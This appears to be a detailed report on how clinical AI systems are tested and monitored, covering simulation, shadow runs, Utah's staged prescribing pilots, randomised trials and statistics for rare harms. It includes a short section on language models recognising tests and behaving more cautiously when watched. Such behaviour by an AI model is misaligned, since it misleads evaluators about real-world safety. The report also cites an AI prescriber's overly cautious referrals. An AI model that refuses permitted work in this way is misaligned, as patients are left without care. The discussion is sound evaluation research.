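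However, an actor has no swollen ankles to examine and no fear of going to hospital. Testing long-term use with actors is also expensive. At ten minutes a day, playing one heart-failure patient for six months would take 30 hours. Testers could have the actor play only selected days, but the actor would then not develop the habits or trust that come with daily use.

### Testing on past records

Testers can use past patient records to try a system on the complexities of real illness without affecting anyone's care. For *RESPClinBench*, Bian, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 427 cases from the outpatient records of people with COPD, a chronic lung disease. The cases drew on repeated visits, medication histories, lung function and other illnesses. Three doctors wrote a reference answer for each case and divided it into specific actions, and a senior specialist checked their work.

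Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed how to manage each patient. An automated judge found a medication-safety risk in 27% of the 2,989 answers and a serious medical risk in 1.4%, or about 43 answers. The judge's scores for overall quality averaged 32 points higher than the percentage of required actions the answers covered, and the two were barely correlated (0.09). An answer could therefore score well on quality but leave out a required action.

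Although the records covered many visits, each model received the whole history at once and answered only once, so its advice could not affect the patient's condition at later visits. All tests on past records have this limit. If a doctor kept a patient on two dose steps and the assistant would have chosen three, the record cannot show what the third step would have done.

Preparing the records can also make the task easier. In Bian and colleagues' study, doctors selected the relevant information and excluded cases that remained ambiguous or had too little evidence, but a clinic has to treat those patients too.

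### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Some language models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently then. A model might respond more cautiously to an obviously invented patient than to a real one, which would make the system look safer than it is. Tidy case descriptions and perfectly spelled messages could reveal that a case is a test.

Pan and colleagues offer indirect evidence on test recognition. They report that misleading cues had little effect on exam questions but a strong effect on realistic cases written by doctors, and suggest that models may have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam language. This evidence is weak, partly because they describe similar cues elsewhere in the paper as highly effective on exam questions. It also concerns familiarity with a type of question rather than recognition that a test is under way. No one appears to have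 published a direct study of test recognition in a working clinical system.

A hospital could check its own simulation by mixing simulated messages with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart. If the model can do so easily, the simulated messages need to be more realistic.

### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. Its inputs include the late results, missing values and unusual images it would get in use. Staff can then compare its output with what clinicians decided and what later happened to the patients.

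In a trial run of Google's mammography AI in England's National Health Service, the AI would have recalled about three times as many women as the first human reader did at one London screening service if used at its original threshold. The researchers could reset the threshold without recalling anyone unnecessarily.

Hospitals can also use a shadow run to compare versions of a model, as Wong and colleagues did when they kept the old Epic Sepsis Model running silently alongside the new one.

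A shadow run cannot show how people will respond to the system, including any alert fatigue or automation bias, because they never see its output. A short run can also miss late harms, such as interval cancers. Measuring whether the system improves patients' health takes a trial.

Conversational systems are harder to test without affecting care. The heart-failure assistant needs patients to answer its questions, and a daily question about swollen ankles may prompt someone to call the clinic. The hospital could test the assistant's dose suggestions in shadow by hiding them from the nurse, but the questions would already be part of care.

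### Staged release

Staged release gives the system real influence over care but gradually reduces human review as evidence accumulates. Typically, clinicians first approve every decision before it takes effect, then review every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah has used this approach in several pilots of AI prescribing.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for Legion Health, whose AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as mania or suicidality. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla Health's account of its pilot, in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne.

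| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Final stage | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure given |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% |

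Published descriptions of Doctronic's thresholds conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The difference matters because the pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients in total, spread evenly, would provide little more than one case per drug. The company has also said it will review only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires review of all of them.

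A numerical pass mark makes it harder for a system to advance on a vague impression of success. Legion's first pass mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. But an agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. Nolla's pilot partly addresses this by also requiring zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Companies in Utah may propose their own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator must approve them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

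### What has happened in Utah

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and was still in its first phase seven months later, Fierce Healthcare reported. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, which would be below the pass marks in the other two pilots, though those pilots may define agreement differently.

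The 91% is hard to interpret. The doctors were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised the figure. But doctors also disagree among themselves, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It also says that the disagreements generally carried mild risk and that an independent evaluation has begun.

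Reviewing a decision also doesn't show what later happens to the patient. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but if a patient is admitted to hospital weeks later and nobody tells the company, the harm may never be counted. The doctors reviewing the renewal would also have only the information available at the time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged in May that neither one AI conversation nor a pharmacy record reliably captures changes in kidney function or blood pressure, which can affect whether a long-term drug is still suitable. The office recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment. It argued that many conventional renewals also rely on limited information, and that a strict requirement would exclude people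 without a regular doctor.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding checks for several others. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90. It proposed no specific check for furosemide, a diuretic used in heart failure that was also on the original drug list. The slides for the medical board later listed one drug as removed but did not name it.

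Utah's programme has expanded. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed four companies with pilots in October: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The state had about 40 further proposals to evaluate, according to its slides.

Changes to a system can undermine the evidence from earlier stages. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals. If the AI approved every request that doctors thought it had referred too cautiously, it would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The 91% agreement rate would not cover those additional cases. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office welcomed the system's caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. The same article cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a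 Stanford professor of health policy and law, that companies may make significant changes after a system is adopted, with less scrutiny than it first received.

The heart-failure clinic could reduce this risk by making its stages reversible. If the company replaced the foundation model or widened the range of doses, a nurse would again approve every dose change until the new version had passed the same tests.

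## What have trials in real care shown, and how long did they last?

In a trial, some patients receive care with a clinical AI system and others without it, and researchers compare what happens to the two groups. A trial therefore includes things that tests leave out or simulate, such as forgetful patients, clinicians who ignore good advice, and the later course of an illness.

### Why randomise?

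If the hospital assigns the assistant to heart-failure patients at random, large groups with and without it should be similar in every other respect, including things nobody measured. If the hospital instead compares patients before and after it introduced the assistant, a new drug or a mild winter might explain any difference. If it compares patients who use the assistant with those who decline it, the users might have been healthier to begin with.

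Trials may measure clinicians' opinions, the process of care (such as which tests were ordered), the number of errors, or patients' health. Opinions and processes are quicker to measure but may not reflect what happens to patients. Raman and colleagues point out that researchers can rely on such substitutes only if earlier studies or a new randomised trial link them to patients' health.

### Patients, clinics or phases

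Randomising individual patients gives the most information for a given number of people. It suits mammography, because software can process one woman's images and not the next woman's. It works less well for software that advises clinicians, because a nurse who saw its suggestions for half of her patients might start applying the same rules to the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike.

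Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole clinics, or the clinicians within them. The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which the trial must grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between those patients' outcomes. The planners of a Kenyan trial described below expected about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even so, their target of 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,000 individually randomised patients.

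In a phased introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the system, and the clinics then adopt it in random order. For example, six heart-failure clinics might spend two months without the assistant, then switch to it one at a time, every two months. This design helps if the hospital cannot train everyone at once, or if staff would object to never getting the assistant. But most of the data with the assistant would come from later months, so researchers would have to separate its effect from other changes over the year, including any software update.

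### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomised individual women at four Swedish sites. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI system Transpara sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. An earlier analysis found that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

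| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main measure was a patient outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues found that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the top of this range was below 1.20, and it was. The range also includes no change and an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although press coverage described one of 12%.

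The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Without AI, many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later screening rounds would help clarify the long-term benefits and risks. The trial involved only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system.

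### A second opinion in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Many patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main measure was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or coming to harm through an error such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged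 each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. The estimated effect of AI ranged from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

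Results were better for measures of clinicians' decisions than for patients' outcomes. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. An earlier study of about 40,000 Penda visits had also linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A tool can help individual patients in this way without measurably changing the average outcome.

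How clinicians responded to the advice may explain part of the difference. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

Over the whole study, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion states that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. The researchers considered extending the trial, but detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design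 or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### A stethoscope that few doctors used

A trial can also find no benefit because clinicians rarely use the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 UK general practices with about 1.5 million registered patients. Doctors in 96 of the practices received a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity and checks these for signs of heart failure and two other conditions.

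The main measure, the number of new heart-failure diagnoses over 12 months, was a process measure. The rate in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.02. Doctors used the device for only 12,725 examinations, fewer than two per 100 registered patients. One of the researchers told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that use declined over time in some practices because the device added extra steps and did not connect well with the record system.

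Patients examined with the stethoscope were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as those who were not. But doctors chose whom to examine, probably people with symptoms, so this comparison was not randomised. Even if the stethoscope doubled detection, using it on 2% of patients with average risk would raise total diagnoses by only 2%, which the trial could not have detected.

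### Disagreement between judges in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a community health worker wrote a plan, read an AI's comments on it, and revised it. A physician independently examined the same patient, decided the actual treatment, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was written with AI help. The researchers randomized which version the physician saw first for 491 patients, but a software error prevented this for the rest.

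No patient was treated according to the AI's advice, so the study could not measure its effect on anyone's health. The researchers did run laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia within a day or two. Their results depended greatly on who was judging:

| Judge | Effect of the AI's comments |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
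| Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients | Share of plans with any error fell by 16 percentage points |
| Treating physicians, same 59 patients | Fell by 4 points, which could be chance |
| Treating physicians, 450 patients | Fell by 1 point, which could be chance |
| Laboratory tests | No significant increase in cases detected |

The treating physicians had met the patients and the academics had only read about them, but this does not prove the treating physicians right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, might have been better at judging future risks.

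The treating physicians did find small improvements. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from about 38%. But tests the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. This increase is the closest thing to a harm in the trials described here, because in ordinary care patients would have had to undergo the tests and perhaps pay for them.

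The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The heart-failure clinic would rely on its nurses to make this kind of choice.

### Conversational systems

AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, has moved from tests with actors to a small study with patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript.

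A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The physician interjected three times, for example to correct AMIE when it referred to a past operation as if it were still to come. Eight weeks after the appointments, researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top suggestion was right in 56%. Evaluators who did not know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value.

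Every patient used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether AMIE improved their health. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental-health problems, and a physician spoke to each patient after the chat to correct any mistakes. As in Utah's pilot, the safety record is for the AI and a physician together. AMIE's record covers a hundred relatively simple cases.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare questions for an appointment against a control, with 802 participants in the US. The chatbot did better in both clinicians' ratings and patients' reports, but the two measures were not significantly correlated, and neither shows whether anyone's health improved. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial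 with the US company Included Health.

### How long the trials lasted

| System | Main measure | Follow-up of each patient | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography AI, Sweden | Patient outcome: interval cancers | 2 years | 20 months of enrolment |
| AI stethoscope, UK | Process: new diagnoses | Up to 12 months | 12 months of use |
| AMIE, US | Safety stops and quality of conversations | 8 weeks, through records | 7 months |
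| AI Consult, Kenya | Patient outcome: treatment failure | 14 days | 12 weeks of enrolment |
| AI comments on care plans, Nigeria | Errors in plans | 1–2 days, for laboratory tests | 4 months |

The length of follow-up limits which harms a trial can detect. Fourteen days is long enough for an untreated infection to get worse, but too short to detect the kidney damage that might follow a year of slightly excessive diuretic doses. Study length also matters because clinicians' habits change. Twelve weeks may not be long enough for clinical officers to lose skills or become careless about checking advice. Agweyu and colleagues raise deskilling as a possible result of longer use.

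### How rare are such trials?

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 |
| Real patient data | 1,048 |
| Prospective randomised trials, included in the row above | 19 |

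About one study in 240 was a randomised trial. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30. The researchers used language models to help sort the papers, so a few may be in the wrong category. The count also leaves out more recent trials, such as the one in Kenya.

Some studies randomise people but do not test patient care. Bean and colleagues asked volunteers to act out invented illnesses. Breda and colleagues randomised nearly 14,000 people with real symptoms but measured the accuracy of the diagnoses, not what happened to the patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight prominent comparisons between physicians and AI, most of which used simulated or tidied-up cases. It concludes that they show AI's reasoning is improving rapidly, but not that AI is safe or effective in real care.

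Trials of other kinds of medical AI are more common. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Han and colleagues that found 86 randomised trials, 70 of which (81%) reported a positive main result. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, and researchers may have been less likely to publish disappointing results. The Kenyan and UK trials, which covered many sites, did not find the benefits they tested for.

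### What if the model has already been replaced?

Developers release new versions faster than researchers can complete trials. MASAI took almost five years to produce its interval-cancer results. Language models change even faster. According to its AEA RCT Registry entry, the Nigerian study used a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. The study's results appeared 16 months later. During the AMIE study, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies were slow, and they reported results for all the patients together.

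A hospital could reasonably object that such trials tested systems it can no longer buy. Agweyu and colleagues partly agree, calling their result a "temporal benchmark" and expecting newer models to reason better. The objection applies to good results as well as disappointing ones, because an update can also remove a benefit that a trial demonstrated.

One reply is that a trial can test a class of systems. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, but it also tested a way of working in which software comments on a clinician's notes and the clinician can ignore the comments. Clinicians may ignore good advice from a newer model too. Results that depend on the quality of the advice are less likely to apply to newer models. In Nigeria, the AI's recommendations were about as likely to move test orders and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them, and a better model might change that.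 Treating several versions as one class would be easier to justify if trials of different versions gave similar results.

A clinic could also keep randomising patients as versions change. Suppose 10% of heart-failure patients are normally admitted to hospital within six months, and the clinic compares 1,000 patients using the assistant with 1,000 receiving usual care. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, too wide to detect a fall from 10% to 8% reliably. If the clinic ran the same comparison for four successive versions and combined the results, the margin would be about 1.3 points, and a fall of that size would probably be clear. The clinic should compare each version with usual care during the same period, in case care has changed in other ways. However, the combined result could hide one bad version among three good ones. A continuous trial also has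 the same ethical drawback as a hold-out group, since some patients would go without the assistant for years.

The medical AI researcher Manrai, quoted by Reiter in *AI for Healthcare*, wants the field to "build, and keep rebuilding" its evidence, and a continuous trial would suit that approach.

A cheaper option is a short test that compares a new version with the one in the trial. The comparison of two Transpara versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations shows how this could work. If two versions give nearly the same output on the same cases, and experts find nothing worrying where they differ, the trial's result probably still applies. The developer should compare every update with the trial version, not just with the previous update. Otherwise, if each update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity and still pass, five updates could lose five points without failing a test.

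A linking test on past cases is of limited use if its measure does not closely track patient outcomes. In Kenya, better notes did not lead to a clear fall in treatment failures, so a new version that produced even better notes would not necessarily help patients. The test also does not show how users would respond to the new version. For example, a new version of the heart-failure assistant might suggest the same doses as before but explain them more persuasively, and nurses might then check them less carefully.

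## How much use without harm would show that serious harm is rare?

Serious harm from a clinical AI system may be too rare for even a large trial to detect. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no deaths or hospital admissions to the AI, but only about 4,700 patients had seen a clinician who used it. A harm-free record can still put an upper limit on how common serious harm is, and that limit gets lower mainly as the record gets longer.

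### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance, p, of causing serious harm, independently of every other use. The chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a harm-free record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

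p ≈ 3/n

This result, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The bound for the Kenyan trial is about 6 in 10,000 patients. The physician supervising Google's AMIE stopped none of 100 conversations, so the bound on the rate of conversations that need stopping is 3%.

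The heart-failure assistant would need about 30,000 consultations without serious harm to support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such harm. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. If it were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no serious harm in that many consultations would be less than 5%. If one serious harm occurred, the clinic would need about 47,000 consultations in total to support the same bound.

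A rate of harm per consultation can make an assistant seem safer than it is. If the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 per consultation, a patient who uses the assistant every day has a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵, or 3.6%. Showing that serious harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients per year would take 3,000 harm-free patient-years, or about 1.1 million consultations at one consultation a day.

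### Unnoticed harms and repeated patients

The rule counts only the harms that somebody notices. When a study reports zero harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Suppose the clinic learns of only half of all serious harms. The rate of noticed harm is then p/2. If nobody notices any harm in n consultations, p/2 ≈ 3/n, so p ≈ 6/n, and the clinic needs twice as many consultations to show that serious harm is equally rare.

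| Consultations with no known serious harm | Upper bound if staff notice every harm | Upper bound if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Consultations with the same patient are not independent either. If 82 people used the assistant daily, they would produce 30,000 consultations in a year, but these would provide little evidence about other kinds of patient. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 between one patient's consultations would give a design effect of about 4.6, so the 30,000 consultations would provide about as much information as 6,500 independent ones.

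The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out in a review of drug safety. If 1,500 of the 30,000 consultations involved patients with kidney disease, the bound for that group would be 20 in 10,000.

### How updates reset the count

If the company updates the heart-failure assistant after every 5,000 consultations, even a perfect record cannot bring the bound for any one version below 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, unless evidence carries over from earlier versions. Six harm-free versions would total 30,000 consultations, but this would only show that their average rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. The patient is using the latest version, whose rate could be several times higher than that average.

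Less frequent updates would give each version a longer record. They would also leave known faults in place for longer.

### When some patients would come to harm anyway

The rule of three works best for harms that could clearly be traced to the AI. Many patients with heart failure develop kidney failure without any AI, so a clinic might never have a harm-free record. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, faced this problem. If none of its 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the rule would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected even if the drug caused none, so the study added comparison groups.

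Comparisons need far more patients. Suppose serious harm affects 1.0 in 1,000 patients under usual care, and the assistant raises this to 1.5. The clinic wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and uses a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

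The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0015, n is about 78,000 patients per group, which would produce about 78 serious harms in one group and 117 in the other. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, was smaller, with about 53,000 women per group. Even a doubling of harm, from 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000, would take about 23,500 patients per group to detect. Control charts, which hospitals use to track a rate over time, are also limited by having so few events.

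Randomising clinics instead of patients raises the number of patients needed again. With 500 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.001 between the outcomes of patients in the same clinic, the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients (the design effect), or about 117,000 per group in 235 clinics. With a correlation of 0.01, each group needs about 470,000 patients. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that even a low correlation matters when clusters are large, and that the usual formula needs care when outcomes are rare.

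Recruiting more patients at the same clinics eventually adds almost no information. However many patients they enrol, k clinics can't provide more information than k/ρ independent patients, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients at the same clinic. At a correlation of 0.001, the limit for 50 clinics per group is 50,000 independent patients, so they could never match 78,000.

### The classic result on ultra-reliable software

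Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common aviation requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that testing could not establish such a claim. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the assessor has no other reason to trust it, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is:

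t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

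Showing that failures are rare remains difficult even when faults are found and fixed. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and each of those left causes failures very rarely. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it had not.

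Clinical AI does not usually need aviation's level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted that human surgery fails fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce risk. A large hospital group could feasibly show that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million harm-free consultations, and no version of the assistant is likely to stay in use long enough to reach that number.

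### What conservative Bayesian methods add

Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, a mathematical description of what the assessor believed before testing. A strong prior can reduce the testing needed, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must essentially believe this before the test begins.

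Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much an unsupported prior can affect the result. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They then take the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the number of uses required to support a reliability claim depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. To claim a 99% probability that a program's next 46 uses would all succeed, an assessor using a standard prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely needed 4,602 failure-free uses. An assessor who committed to only a few features of that prior needed between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the totals were 9,229 and between 52,000 and 63,000. For some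 sets of beliefs, no amount of later success could support the claim after a single failure.

These methods show how much a claim depends on the choice of prior, but they produce no new evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a clinic that treated 6 in 10,000 as the assistant's actual rate of harm might reject a system that was safer than its usual care.

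Claims about the near future need less evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 5,000 harm-free consultations give a 50% chance that the next 5,000 will be harm-free, but a 91% chance that the next 500 will be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that applies this idea to self-driving cars. Under this method, developers keep early deployment small enough to contain the risk, then expand it as safe operation accumulates.

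### Near misses

Near misses are more common than harms, so they provide information sooner. The intensive care guideline *Quality indicators for ICU* defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused injury or damage but did not. If one near miss in 50 led to serious harm, then 20 near misses in 5,000 consultations would suggest a rate of serious harm of about 0.8 in 10,000.

This works only if the ratio of near misses to harms is known and stays constant. The guideline mentions an industrial ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury, which people call a law although it was only an estimate. In the heart-failure clinic, the ratio would depend on how many errors the nurse catches. In the earlier example of 200 wrong suggestions a year, if her catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, recorded near misses would fall from 180 to 120. The clinic's figures would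 appear to improve, although the number of errors reaching patients would have risen from 20 to 80.

### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

Testers can also concentrate on the situations most likely to cause harm. Zhao describes testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in practice, then reweighting the results to match normal use. If w is the share of consultations that are dangerous, then:

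overall failure rate = w × (rate in dangerous cases) + (1 − w) × (rate in ordinary cases)

Suppose 1% of the assistant's consultations involve vomiting, failing kidneys or another known danger. If it handles 300 such cases correctly, its failure rate in them is below 1% by the rule of three, so they add at most 1 failure per 10,000 consultations to the overall rate. The 300 cases can come from simulated patients or past records.

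Using fewer tests depends on knowing which cases are dangerous and how common they are. If dangerous cases make up 2% of consultations, the same 300 tests give a bound of 2 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that ordinary cases cause almost no harm. Without that assumption, the clinic would again need about 30,000 ordinary cases.

Simulation could supply these tests quickly. Butler and Finelli acknowledged an exception to their result for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and the assistant is slow in this sense, with only one consultation per patient per day. But someone has to judge each answer, and at five minutes each, 30,000 answers would take a clinician 2,500 hours. If an automated judge missed half of the dangerous errors, the number of tests needed would double, just as it does for unnoticed harms.

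### Pooling hospitals

Six hospitals using the same version of the assistant could together record 30,000 consultations with only 5,000 each. Pooling their results assumes that the risk is similar at every site, which is doubtful when patients, thresholds and staffing differ. Suppose the assistant is harmless at five hospitals but causes serious harm in 5 of every 10,000 consultations at the sixth. There is still an 8% chance that all 30,000 consultations will pass without serious harm. The average risk across the six hospitals would be below 1 in 10,000, but patients at the sixth would face a risk of 5 in 10,000.

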